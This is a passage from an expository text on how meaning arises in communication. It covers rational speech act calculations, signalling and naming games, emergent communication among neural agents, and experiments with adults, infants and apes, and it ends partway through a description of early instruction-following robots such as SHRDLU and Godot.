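Grice described in words how a hearer works out what a speaker means from what the speaker says. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, expressed this kind of reasoning mathematically. Their rational speech act model starts from a dictionary, a table of which words are true of which things, and calculates what a listener should conclude from a speaker's choice of word. Other modellers start with signals that have no meaning at first and show how a dictionary can develop as speakers and listeners use them.

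### Reasoning from a dictionary

Suppose a speaker and a listener can both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out the model as three equations. The first describes a literal listener, L₀, who knows what the words mean and nothing about speakers:

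L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · ⟦u⟧(s)

Here u is the word and s is an object the speaker may have in mind. P(s) is the probability the listener gave that object before hearing anything, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the word is true of the object and 0 if it isn't. The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side gives each object's probability once the values for all the objects are scaled to add up to 1.

The second equation describes a speaker, S₁, who chooses words by their likely effect on the literal listener:

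S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is a penalty for saying the word u, which might depend on the word's length. The rationality parameter α controls how strongly the speaker prefers the best word. If C(u) is 0 for every word and α is 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and the speaker chooses each word with probability proportional to L₀(s | u).

The third equation describes a pragmatic listener, L₁, who reasons about that speaker:

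L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s)

If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, the calculation for "blue" goes as follows:

1. "Blue" is true of two objects, so the literal listener gives each of them 0.5.
2. A speaker who has the blue square in mind can say "blue" or "square". Either word would leave the literal listener at 0.5, so she says each half of the time.
3. A speaker who has the blue circle in mind can say "blue", which leaves the literal listener at 0.5, or "circle", which takes him to 1. She therefore says "blue" a third of the time and "circle" two thirds of the time.
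4. The pragmatic listener compares 1/2 with 1/3. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.6 and 0.4.

| Object | Literal listener after "blue" | Speaker's chance of saying "blue" for it | Pragmatic listener after "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| Blue circle | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". If α is 2, the speaker avoids the vaguer word more often, and the listener gives the square a probability of 0.71. The listener's expectations can reverse this preference. If he already thought the blue circle three times as likely as the blue square, he would give the circle 2/3 after hearing "blue". A literal listener with the same expectations would give it 3/4, so taking the speaker's choice of word into account still lowers the circle's probability.

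Frank and Goodman compared the model with the answers of 745 people recruited online. Some chose a word for an object. Others were told only that a speaker had used an unknown word, and their guesses about which object it referred to supplied P(s). A third group was told the word and bet on which object the speaker meant. The model fitted these bets closely. However, *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) reported three experiments in which the model did no better than a literal listener with the same expectations. The close fit is therefore weak evidence that people take the model's extra steps, at least in a single round with a stranger online.

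The calculation depends on the table ⟦u⟧. If every word were true of every object, the literal listener would learn nothing from any word, so the speaker would have no reason to prefer one, and the pragmatic listener would learn nothing either. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) describes the literal listener as "initialized from the lexicon". The model therefore puts semantics at the base, as Grice did. Some versions leave part of an entry open, so that the listener works out from the context how tall something must be to count as "tall". As in the view that "red" has a slot for a shade, the dictionary still has to supply the slot.

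### Signals that start with no meaning

In Lewis's signalling games of 1969, the players were highly rational and could use options that naturally stood out to establish a convention. According to *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021), the philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that much simpler players could establish a convention without high rationality or options that stood out.

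Suppose a robot in the kitchen can see whether the mug is on the shelf or in the sink. It plays a high or a low tone to a second robot in the hall, which can't see the mug and has to drive to one place or the other. Both robots score 1 if the second one finds the mug and 0 if it doesn't. Each robot has four possible strategies, which makes 16 pairs. If the mug is equally often in each place, their average scores are as follows:

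| Kitchen robot | Hall robot: shelf on high, sink on low | Hall robot: sink on high, shelf on low | Hall robot: always shelf | Hall robot: always sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High for shelf, low for sink | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Low for shelf, high for sink | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always high | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always low | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Only two pairs of strategies are perfect signalling systems, and nothing about the tones favours one over the other. The robots can also get stuck, as *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* points out. If the kitchen robot always plays the high tone and the hall robot always drives to the shelf, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

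Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, proved that very simple learners get out of this trap. The kitchen robot has one urn for "shelf" and one for "sink", each holding a "high" ball and a "low" ball. The hall robot has an urn for each tone, each holding a "shelf" ball and a "sink" ball. In every round:

1. The kitchen robot draws a ball from the urn for the mug's location and plays that tone.
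2. The hall robot draws a ball from the urn for that tone and drives to that place.
3. Both put their balls back. If the hall robot found the mug, each adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn. If not, nothing changes.

Let a and b be the "high" and "low" balls in the kitchen robot's shelf urn, and c and d those in its sink urn, each as a share of all four kinds. The hall robot's urns always hold matching numbers, because the two robots add balls together. The chance of success in the next round is then

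1/2 + (ad − bc)² / [2(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)]

At the start all four shares are equal, so ad − bc is zero and the tone carries no information. If the robots then succeed once with the low tone and the sink, a, b and c become 0.2 and d becomes 0.4, which raises the chance of success from 1/2 to only 37/72. But Argiento and colleagues show that once ad − bc moves away from zero, learning tends to push it further in the same direction, and that the randomness of the draws keeps it from settling at zero. They prove that, with probability 1, the proportion of successful rounds approaches 1. The robots are equally likely to end up with either of the two perfect systems.

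The proof assumes two equally likely states. In simulations where the states were not equally likely, the receiver sometimes learned to ignore the signal. Ignoring it can work well: if the mug is in the sink nine times out of ten, a hall robot that always drives there succeeds 90% of the time. In simulations with three states, three signals and three acts, learning sometimes ended with one signal used for two states and the other two signals both used for the third. Such a code succeeds only two thirds of the time. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, later proved that learning can end in codes of this kind.

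Even a perfect signaling system leaves the meaning of a signal partly open. The low tone could mean "The mug is in the sink" or "Go to the sink". *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* holds that it refers to a state paired with an act and is not clearly a statement or a command. Lewis thought the difference depended on who has to deliberate. If a doctor decides what a patient should take and tells him, her words are an instruction. If she gives him a diagnosis and he has to decide what to do about it, her words are a report. Neither robot deliberates, so nothing in the game makes the tone a statement or a command.

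Two agents can communicate successfully without sharing a code. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents in separate environments take turns as sender and receiver. The sender saw a red or green state but couldn't see the receiver's action, and the receiver acted without seeing the state. All the pairs learned to succeed, but in about half of 1,000 runs the two agents used the signals in opposite ways. One agent might send "x" for red while its partner sent "y" for red, and each had learned to respond correctly to the other.

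When a third agent joined, these pairs could not adapt, because the two would respond in opposite ways to any signal the newcomer sent. Three agents who all talked to one another from the start almost always developed a single code. Each had to interpret signals from two partners in the same way, so those partners had to send the same signals. Three agents were not enough if two never talked to each other. A robot that has dealt with only one owner could therefore serve her perfectly for years without using words the way she does.

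### Agreeing on a name

In the naming game, which the computer scientist Luc Steels introduced and later ran on physical robots, a whole population has to agree on what to call something. Baronchelli (2017), in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, describes a version with as few parts as possible. Each agent keeps a list of words for one object, and all the lists start empty. In every round, two agents meet at random and follow this rule:

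- The speaker says a word chosen at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
- If the hearer already has the word, both agents delete every other word from their lists.
- If the hearer doesn't have it, the hearer adds it.

Three agents could agree in four rounds:

| Round | A's list | B's list | C's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A invents "tiba" and says it to B | tiba | tiba | (empty) |
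| C invents "voru" and says it to B | tiba | tiba, voru | voru |
| B says "tiba" to C | tiba | tiba, voru | voru, tiba |
| C says "tiba" to B | tiba | tiba | tiba |

Earlier versions of the naming game gave each word a weight, which rose when communication succeeded and fell when it failed, but populations reach agreement without weights. In a large population, agents first invent about one word for every two agents. The words then spread, and agreement comes quite suddenly. The number of rounds needed grows roughly as N^1.5 for N agents, so doubling the population multiplies the rounds by about 2.8.

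After a failure, the hearer has to know which object the new word is for. Baronchelli assumes that the speaker can point to it, and in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* the speaker may also fetch it. The agents therefore start with a shared way to communicate. A person who sees someone point at a mug might wonder whether the new word is for the mug, its colour or its owner. The agents don't face this ambiguity, because the model contains only objects.

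### Neural networks that develop a code

Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, gave each agent small neural networks instead of a list. In one version, two agents look at ten photographs of faces. The speaker sends one of 100 symbols to indicate a target face, and the listener has to pick out that face. The speaker tends to choose a symbol that fits the target much better than it fits the other faces. It is similar to the speaker in the rational speech act model, except that it has to learn what each symbol fits.

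If the listener picks the right face, the speaker becomes more likely to use that symbol again. If not, the listener learns which face it should have picked. Listeners also learn to imitate, so that when they speak they tend to use the symbols they have heard. Groups of ten agents played two million rounds, with these results on new photographs:

| Agents | Successful rounds | Chance that two agents use the same symbol for the same scene |
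|---|---|---|
| Full model | 97% | 83% |
| Without imitation | 99% | 68% |
| Speakers ignore the other nine faces | 38% | 16% |
| Half only speak, half only listen | 89% | 14% |

The agents that only listened learned each speaker's private language, so the group succeeded fairly well without a common language. When agents both spoke and listened, they converged on a shared one. On a different set of images, a population of 1,000 reached 96% success with 92% agreement. Shared codes were also easier to learn. Newcomers needed about 10,000 rounds to learn the code of a group that had not imitated, and fewer than 5,000 when imitation was strongest. The symbols did not correspond to English words; one, for example, tended to go with faces that were young, smiling and blond.

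In *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents*, Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2020) trained a teacher and a student in alternation, each adapting to the other, until the student could infer why the teacher chose one symbol over another. Given a blue sphere, a red sphere and a blue cone, such a student takes "blue" to mean the blue sphere, since "cone" would have picked out the blue cone. The researchers programmed in Bayes' rule and had the teacher keep an estimate of what the student believed, so the agents learned only part of this reasoning through practice.

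### What the modeller supplies

The urns start with no dictionary and end with one, which someone who puts use first can cite as support. But the modeller has already divided the kitchen into two states, given the hall robot two acts, and decided which act is rewarded in each state. The kitchen robot can tell a mug on the shelf from a mug in the sink before it has a signal for either. A semanticist could say that the low tone got its truth condition from a distinction the robot could already make. The robots also receive the same score, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. Toquebiau and colleagues likewise fixed the number of symbols, set the reward and revealed the target after each failure. They first passed the photographs of faces through a network already trained on other images.

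The rational speech act model assumes more, since the modeller chooses the objects, the words, the expectations and the dictionary. A philosopher who thinks use comes before meaning can reply that the dictionary is just a record of earlier use. The first equation would work as well with a dictionary that agents had developed in a signalling game as with one that a linguist had typed in. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) places a listener of this kind in a version of Lewis's game with images, although it too starts from assumed literal meanings.

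The equations describe what a listener should conclude from words that already have meanings, while the signalling games describe how words could have acquired those meanings. Lewis made a similar division in "Languages and Language", and it can be accepted both by those who think meaning explains use and by those who think use explains meaning. The order of the steps in a model reflects what the modeller wanted to calculate, and doesn't show which view is right.

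Philosophers would also disagree about whether the urns mean anything. Grice would say they don't, because the robots have no intentions, and Brandom would say the tones are only labels. Coelho Mollo and Millière have more reason to say the urns do mean something, because success in finding the mug has shaped their contents.

### An ambiguous request

Suppose a blue mug, a blue bowl and a green mug are on the counter, and the woman says, "Bring me the blue one." These objects are related just as the two squares and the circle were, so a robot using the rational speech act model would give the blue mug a probability of 0.6 and the blue bowl 0.4. If the robot assumed that she could just as easily have said "the blue mug" or "the blue bowl", the blue mug's probability would fall to 0.56. Scontras and colleagues say there is still no settled way to choose which alternatives to include.

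With odds like these, the robot should probably ask for clarification. If a wrong trip wastes a minute, a 0.4 chance of one wastes 24 seconds on average, while a question may take only five. The three equations don't include the option of asking, so an engineer would have to add it. Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* that a robot also needs information about the task to understand many requests. A robot asked to "pass the knife" has to consider what the cook is doing before it chooses between a butter knife, a bread knife and a steak knife.

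A robot that learned only by reinforcement would have to guess the first time this woman asked for "the blue one". Over many mornings it could learn which mug she wants when she says this, even if she calls a turquoise mug blue. But if she nearly always wanted the same mug, it might learn to bring that mug whatever she said.

When communication fails in the naming game, the speaker points to the intended object and the hearer learns from this immediately. A robot could combine this with the rational speech act model by starting with an ordinary dictionary and revising it when people correct it. Suppose a woman asks for something blue, the robot brings a bowl, and she points to a turquoise mug instead. The robot could then widen its entry for "blue" and use the new entry to interpret her next request.

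## Experiments with adults, infants and apes

Unlike the agents in the naming game, which start with no words, people who need a name for something already share a language, and psychologists can record how they use it to agree on one. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) gave eight pairs of students cards showing 12 abstract figures from the Chinese puzzle game tangram. The two students sat on either side of a screen with identical sets of cards. One of them, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to talk the other, the matcher, through arranging hers the same way. They did this six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

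### Naming figures and building models

In the first round, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the director called it "the ice skater". Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Matchers asked for more description on 36% of the figures in the first round and on 3% in the last.

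Within a round, directors' descriptions got shorter as fewer figures remained. In the first round they shortened by 4.6 words from one position to the next, but in the sixth by only 0.4, although the number of remaining figures fell just as fast. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that by the sixth round the pairs were relying on descriptions both partners had already accepted, rather than directors simply saying enough to separate each figure from the others still on the table. Krauss and Weinheimer had found in the 1960s that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could answer.

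"The ice skater" came to refer to a piece of black paper because two people treated it as that piece's name, as someone who puts use first can point out. But the matcher could accept the name only because she already knew what ice skaters look like. The pairs were adding to a vocabulary they already shared, so their success doesn't show how that vocabulary began.

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, tested how much it helps a speaker to see what the listener is doing. A director told a builder how to assemble ten small Lego models. In 14 pairs the director could see the builder's blocks and hands, and in another 14 a low barrier hid them. Ten more directors recorded their instructions, and ten builders later worked from the recordings.

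| Condition | Time per model | Models with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Talking, workspace visible | 90 seconds | 5 of 140 |
| Talking, workspace hidden | 194 seconds | 7 of 140 |
| Recorded instructions | 245 seconds to build | 39 of 100 |

When directors could see the workspace, builders could ask questions without speaking. They held up a block for the director to inspect, or held it just above where they thought it should go. Directors nearly always responded to these gestures, sometimes by changing an instruction halfway through. In the one model that Clark and Krych timed in detail, pairs spent 5% of their time checking that a block was in the right place, compared with 21% when the workspace was hidden. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference.

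The recordings failed mainly because the instructions were bad. The first builder to use the worst set got all ten models wrong, and when Clark and Krych gave the same set to a second builder, he got nine wrong. A director talking to a live partner would have noticed the problem at the first misplaced block.

A shared view therefore made people much faster but barely more accurate, while being able to answer back made them far more accurate. Neither was necessary, since builders working from recordings still got 61 models right. But those builders had real blocks in front of them and many years of experience talking about objects with other people. The experiment doesn't show what a listener without that experience would have understood.

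### Looking at the wrong towel

Someone who hears "Put the apple on the towel in the box" may think for a moment that the apple should go on the towel. Spivey, Tanenhaus and colleagues (2002), in *Eye movements and spoken language comprehension*, give the full report of an experiment, first published in 1995, on whether the objects in view prevent this mistake. Six people wore a device that tracked their eyes while they followed spoken instructions to move real objects. There was always an apple on a towel, an empty towel and a box. The fourth item varied:

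- With a pencil as the fourth item, people looked at the empty towel on 55% of trials, about half a second after hearing "towel". They never did so when the instruction was "Put the apple that's on the towel in the box".
- With a second apple, on a napkin, they looked at the empty towel on only 14% of trials, and the wording made no difference. They needed to know which apple was meant, and took "on the towel" as the answer.
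- With a group of three more apples, they never looked at the empty towel when the wording was ambiguous.

In the case with four apples, people looked straight at the single apple when they heard "the apple", so they seem to have already known which one to move. Yet they took "on the towel" as a description. Spivey and colleagues attribute this to the meaning of "the". A speaker who says just "the apple" implies that there is only one, so when there are four, a listener expects the phrase to continue. The semanticist's entry for "the", which requires exactly one object to pass the test, seems to guide people's interpretation before the sentence ends.

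The results were similar for six more people who heard recorded instructions, which ruled out hints in the experimenter's voice. This is evidence against the theory that listeners first work out the syntax alone and consult the scene afterwards. The results are compatible with the semantics-first view, which is about what explains meaning, not what happens in the first half second.

An experiment with twelve people and four objects provides limited evidence. Ferreira, Foucart and Engelhardt (2013), in *Language processing in the visual world*, repeated the comparison between one and two possible objects, using pictures on a screen and sentences such as "Put the book on the chair in the bucket". They gave 32 people three seconds to look at the pictures before the sentence began. With one book in view, people looked at the empty chair on 46% of trials when the wording was ambiguous and 33%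 when it was clear. With two books, the figures were 35% and 36%, so ambiguous wording drew more looks to the chair only when there was one book, as in the original experiment. This pattern disappeared in another 32 people who saw the pictures only when the sentence started, and also when the display contained more objects.

Ferreira and colleagues suspect that people used the preview to guess the instruction. With only four objects and a long series of requests to move one of them, the speaker could say little else. The kind of phrase may matter too. *Does a walk-through video help the parser down the garden-path?* mentions a similar experiment that used sentences such as "Tickle the pig with the fan" and got results that contradicted those for the apple and towel. The researchers thought the results differed because "with the fan" can name an instrument, whereas "on the towel" names a place.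 A kitchen contains far more than four objects, but someone who lives there has had much longer than three seconds to look at them.

### Pointing and first words

Most infants begin to point at around their first birthday, when they can say very few words. Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2004), in *Twelve-month-olds point to share attention and interest*, varied how an adult reacted when an infant pointed at an event. Infants pointed on more trials when the adult looked back and forth between the event and the infant and showed interest. When the adult looked only at the event, or responded only to the infant, infants pointed on fewer trials but repeated the gesture more often within a trial, as if it hadn't yet worked. In a later experiment, infants of the same age watched an adult search for a misplaced object and tended to point to it rather than to another object that was also out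 of place.

These infants seem to want an adult to attend to something with them, or to find something, before they can say so, which fits the pragmatics-first view well. But infants also know some words before they point. In *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns*, Bergelson and Swingley (2012) had parents name something in view, such as a food or body part, and found that infants tended to look at what the parent had named. The infants might be able to do this just by associating a sound with a sight.

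Linking words to whatever is in view doesn't fully explain how slightly older children learn them. Baldwin (1993), in *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference*, let toddlers play with one new toy while another was hidden in a container. While the child was looking at the toy in hand, the experimenter looked into the container and said a new word. A learner that only linked each word to what it was seeing would have attached the word to the toy in hand. Children of about 18 months attached it to the hidden toy the experimenter was looking at.

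The virtual program that learned "This is a dax" didn't have this problem because the right object was always in view when it heard the new word. A household robot will often hear a word while its camera is pointing at something else. To learn as these toddlers did, it would have to follow the speaker's gaze and use what she is attending to as a guide to what she means. Learning this way requires a shared situation, but not the full set of intentions in Grice's analysis.

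### Words for what one has never sensed

John Locke thought that a person born blind could memorise facts about colours without understanding them. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, a study from Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations. Stop signs have to be the same colour to work, but cars don't.

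In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (2019), Bedny and colleagues asked people to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. Speakers who had been blind from birth organised verbs of seeing and shining in much the same way as sighted speakers. The blind speakers knew, for instance, that staring lasts longer than peeking.

Brandom's parrot can label red things but can't draw any conclusions from the label. The blind participants were in nearly the opposite position, since they could reason about colours they couldn't see. If that counts as understanding "yellow", then understanding a word doesn't require the matching sense. A follower of Harnad can reply that these people built their knowledge of colour on touch, hearing and a lifetime of handling bananas. The studies show that people can do without one sense, which is much weaker evidence than we would need to conclude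 that a program can do without all of them.

Other researchers have looked for evidence that understanding a word involves reliving the experience it describes. Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller (2004), in *Somatotopic representation of action words in human motor and premotor cortex*, scanned people's brains while they silently read words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The words activated areas in or next to those active when the same people moved their tongue, fingers or feet. This could mean that people understand "kick" partly by preparing to kick, or that they understand the word first and then imagine kicking. The scans take seconds to register a change, so they can't easily distinguish between these explanations.

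In *Grounding language in action*, Glenberg and Kaschak (2002) asked people to judge whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People were quicker when the movement matched the sentence, for example when they moved the hand away to accept "Close the drawer". Researchers at 18 laboratories, including Glenberg and Kaschak, later ran a preregistered version of the experiment. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2022) report that none of the laboratories found a reliable effect and that the combined estimate was essentially zero. This removes one of the best-known reasons for thinking that the motor system contributes to understanding, though it doesn't overturn the evidence from brain scans. For the moment, the evidence that a robot needs limbs to understand "kick" or "close" is weak.

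### Open intentions before language

Scott-Phillips (2016), in *Pragmatics and the aims of language evolution*, argues that people could communicate openly before they had language, and that language grew out of this ability. He distinguishes weak from strong pragmatics. Weak pragmatics means only that a signal's effect depends on where and when an animal produces it, which is common throughout nature. Strong pragmatics is the ability to communicate by expressing and recognising intentions, as Grice described, and Scott-Phillips thinks it is probably unique to humans.

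A cook can ask a friend for help without words or an agreed signal by pushing a pile of unchopped vegetables towards the friend and making sure the friend notices. The friend recognises that the cook is trying to communicate something and works out what it is. Scott-Phillips sees a language as a set of conventions that makes this ability to communicate vastly more powerful. With words, the cook can also ask for help with next week's dinner.

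He contrasts open communication with codes, in which each signal has a fixed meaning, like the high and low tones in the robots' signalling game. Lewis's example was the sexton of the Old North Church in Boston, who was to hang one lantern if the British came by land and two if they came by sea. If they had come both ways, the code would have had no signal for it. A resourceful sexton might have hung three lanterns, and people who knew the code might have guessed what he meant. Scott-Phillips argues in his book *Speaking Our Minds* that no series of small steps leads from a code to this sort of improvisation, and that our ancestors first had to become good enough at reading one another's minds.

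### What monkeys convey

The philosopher Dorit Bar-On thinks that researchers who advocate a "pragmatics-first" approach to the origins of language have relied on two different ideas of pragmatics, both inadequate. In this debate, the phrase concerns what evolved first, not what explains meaning. One idea, which she names after Carnap, covers only how a signal's content varies with facts such as the time, the place and who produced it. This is too weak, because a deer's footprint also conveys different things depending on where and when it was made, even though the deer wasn't communicating. The other idea, Grice's, requires both parties to reason about each other's states of mind, which is so demanding that probably no animal signal qualifies. We would also have to explain how our ancestors came to have such complex thoughts about thoughts, which is about as hard as explaining language.

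Monkey calls show why the choice matters. In the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast, male Campbell's monkeys call "krak" when a leopard is near. On Tiwai Island in Sierra Leone, which has long had no leopards, they use the same call for any danger. The linguist Philippe Schlenker and his colleagues propose that "krak" is a general alarm in both places. The monkeys also have more specific calls, including "hok" for threats from above and "krak-oo" for minor disturbances on the ground. A listener who hears a plain "krak" can therefore rule these out, which leaves a serious danger on the ground. In the Taï Forest, that means a leopard. The listener in the rational speech act model reasons similarly when it hears "blue" and infers that the speaker probably didn't mean the circle.

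Schlenker and colleagues claim only that the rule fits the calls, not that monkeys think about one another's intentions. Bar-On objects that such a rule could also fit things that aren't communication. If white smoke were a sign of a chemical fire, someone who saw ordinary smoke could rule out a chemical fire by the same reasoning, even though smoke isn't directed at an audience. So we can't tell from the good fit whether monkeys do anything resembling what people do.

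Bar-On proposes a middle notion for signals whose success depends on animals responding to each other's states of mind without having to think about them as states of mind. An animal can respond to another's alarm by noticing its posture and where it is looking. Putty-nosed monkeys may do this. Males give a "pyow" call in many situations, and listeners try to see what the caller is doing. Females who can see him join in with alarm calls only if he looks alert and is staring at a threat.

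### What apes do with gestures

Great apes give clearer evidence of this middle kind of communication. Sterelny (2017), in *From code to speaker meaning*, reviews studies of their gestures, which are not a simple code. A chimpanzee has several gestures for getting the same response, and often tries one after another when its partner doesn't react. It can also use one gesture to ask for different things, so its partner has to work out from the context which one it wants. Apes mostly use silent gestures only when their partner is looking at them.

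Researchers usually infer what an ape wanted from what made it stop gesturing. This test is sensible but leaves room for doubt because, as the philosopher Richard Moore points out, some gestures may only attract attention, with the partner guessing the rest. Apes also seem to have few ways of adding new gestures, even though gorillas have at least 102, according to one study. Observers have reported apes acting out what they want, including a chimpanzee mother who mimed a way of opening nuts for her young. Most of these reports are of captive animals and depend on an observer's interpretation of a single event, so Sterelny treats them with caution.

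In a 2016 experiment by Manuel Bohn and his colleagues, chimpanzees could ask for ordinary food that was in view, or point to an empty plate that had earlier held something better. Pointing to the plate makes sense only if the other party knows what used to be on it. The researchers found some evidence that the chimpanzees took this knowledge into account, which would be a simple form of common ground.

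Chimpanzee calls may be flexible too. Anne Marijke Schel and colleagues reported in 2013 that chimpanzees who came across a snake often checked who was nearby before they called, looked back and forth between the others and the snake, and kept calling until everyone was safe. An automatic reaction to seeing a snake wouldn't depend on the audience like this. But these findings don't show that a chimpanzee wants others to recognise its intention to warn them.

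### Small steps from codes

Sterelny rejects Scott-Phillips's claim that communication must be either a code or fully Gricean. He suggests ways our ancestors could have made their codes more flexible as they became cleverer. For example, someone who wanted company on a hunt might have mimed hunting in front of the others. The mime resembles a hunt, and people about to go hunting already fiddle with their spears, so the audience could guess what the performer wanted. Both sides would need the idea of a goal, and the performer would need to know what the others could see, but neither would need beliefs about intentions to produce beliefs.

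His other example starts with footprints and broken branches, from which a tracker can work out who went where, although nobody left them for that purpose. A traveller might break branches on purpose to find the way home, and later lay them at a fork for people following behind. By then the branches are a signal, but a follower can respond in different ways, such as taking the same path or deciding to search somewhere else for food.

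This is one reason Sterelny thinks signalling games can't describe the whole path to language. In those games, each signal survives because responding to it correctly brings a reward, as when the hall robot finds the mug. Much of what people tell one another leads to no particular action, so the benefit must come from communicating in general. He offers the mime and the branches as plausible possibilities, but there is no direct evidence that either happened. Still, if Scott-Phillips is claiming that a gradual path is impossible, a plausible one is a relevant reply.

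Sterelny's best evidence comes from children. Three-year-olds hold conversations, get jokes and often grasp what a speaker means beyond the words. But they usually fail spoken versions of the false belief test, which asks, for example, where someone will look for a toy that was moved while they were out of the room. A child who struggles to work out someone else's mistaken belief is unlikely to be keeping track of what a speaker intends her to believe about his intentions. So it seems that people can converse quite well without meeting Grice's conditions.

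Scott-Phillips replies that some experiments measuring where infants look, and for how long, suggest that they expect people to act on false beliefs well before they can pass the spoken test. He also compares reading minds to seeing, which takes no effort even though it is extremely complicated to describe. Sterelny doubts that the comparison extends to conversation. A fast, automatic system might keep track of what other people can see, but a listener also has to draw on past dealings with the speaker and on what they both know, quickly enough to keep up with speech.

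He therefore suggests that a child can make a request openly without intending it to be open. She makes sure that her father is looking, holds out her cup and does nothing to hide what she wants. An engineer could give a robot this ability more easily than nested beliefs about intentions. The robot would have to notice whether the woman was looking before it held up a mug for her to approve, much as the Lego builders held up their blocks.

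### First in time and first in explanation

Even if Scott-Phillips is right that our ancestors communicated openly long before they had sentences, it would not follow that use explains what sentences mean now. Coins are far older than central banks, but a coin's value today depends on one. A semanticist can accept this history and still say that the truth conditions of "You can bring me the other mug" explain how the woman manages to ask for the mug.

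If codes came first in development or evolution, that would not establish the semantics-first view either, because the view is about what comes first in explanation. A vervet monkey's alarm call has a fixed meaning, but someone who puts use first will say that it has this meaning because of how monkeys give the call and respond to it.

The order in which abilities develop can still refute claims about which abilities depend on others. If infants point to inform people before they can talk, then informing people doesn't require language. If three-year-olds mean things by their words without nested intentions, then Grice's analysis is too demanding, at least as an account of what every speaker does. And since blind people can reason about colour, sight can't be a requirement for understanding every colour word.

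Children point and follow gaze before they speak in sentences, but machines needn't learn in that order. Language models learned to write fluent sentences without doing either, and engineers are now connecting them to cameras and arms. This difference in order doesn't settle whether the resulting machines understand a request.

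## Robots built to act on what people say

Computers carried out instructions in ordinary English about fifty years before language models could write it fluently. The builders of the early systems wrote nearly all the knowledge their machines used by hand, so they had to decide what counts as a word's meaning. Current robots learn most of this knowledge from data, which makes them more capable but harder to interpret.

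### SHRDLU and its blocks

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1968 and 1970, and described it in *Understanding Natural Language* (1972). People typed sentences to it, and it moved a simulated arm among coloured blocks and pyramids that existed only in the computer. In Winograd's sample conversation, someone asks it to find a block taller than the one it is holding and put it into the box. The program dealt with this roughly as follows:

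1. It parsed the sentence and turned the description of the block into a small search program. This looked through a database for something that was a block and was taller than the object in the arm's grip.
2. It had to decide whether "it" meant the taller block or the one in the arm's grip. It chose the taller block and printed this assumption for the person to see.
3. It treated the block's being in the box as a goal, and worked out what had to happen first, such as putting down the block it was holding.
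4. It moved the arm, and recorded which goal each movement served.

Because it kept this record, SHRDLU could answer a series of "why" questions by giving the goal behind each action, until it replied that the person had asked it to. When someone told it to grasp "the pyramid" and there were several, it replied that it didn't know which one they meant. A semanticist's definition of "the" would lead us to expect this response.

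Winograd gave SHRDLU a database of the position, size and colour of every block, so the program never had to see anything and could not misidentify an object. Searle named SHRDLU among the programs to which his Chinese room argument applied. The demonstration showed that one program could combine parsing, reference and planning well enough to hold a sensible conversation about a table of blocks. It did not show whether the method would work anywhere else, and Winograd came to doubt that it would. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that understanding depends on a shared background that nobody can fully write down.

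### Logic on a moving robot

*Meaningful conversation with mobile robots* (Bos and Oka, 2007) describes Godot, a wheeled robot about 150 centimetres tall that people could talk to. Godot used sonar, infrared sensors and a map to get around. Its builders used discourse representation theory, a branch of formal semantics that represents the meaning of a whole conversation and not just of separate sentences. If someone said "I left my mug in the kitchen" and then "Go there and take it", the robot used the theory to connect "there" to the kitchen and "it" to the mug.

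Bos and Oka trace the command "Switch every light in the kitchen on" through the system:

1. The speech recogniser produced a logical form, which it built from entries with λ much like those for "The robot holds a mug".
2. The system added what it knew about the present situation and about the world in general.
3. It translated the result into a formula. Without the parts that keep track of time and action, the core is ∀y ((light(y) ∧ in(y, k)) → on(y)), which says that everything that is a light in kitchen k is on. The formula requires this to hold after the robot has acted.
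4. A program called a model builder tried to construct a situation that made the formula true. At the same time, a theorem prover tried to show that there could be no such situation. As soon as one succeeded, the system stopped the other.
5. The model builder found a situation with two lights, d6 and d7, which were off before the action and on after it. From this the system worked out that it should supply power to d6 and d7.

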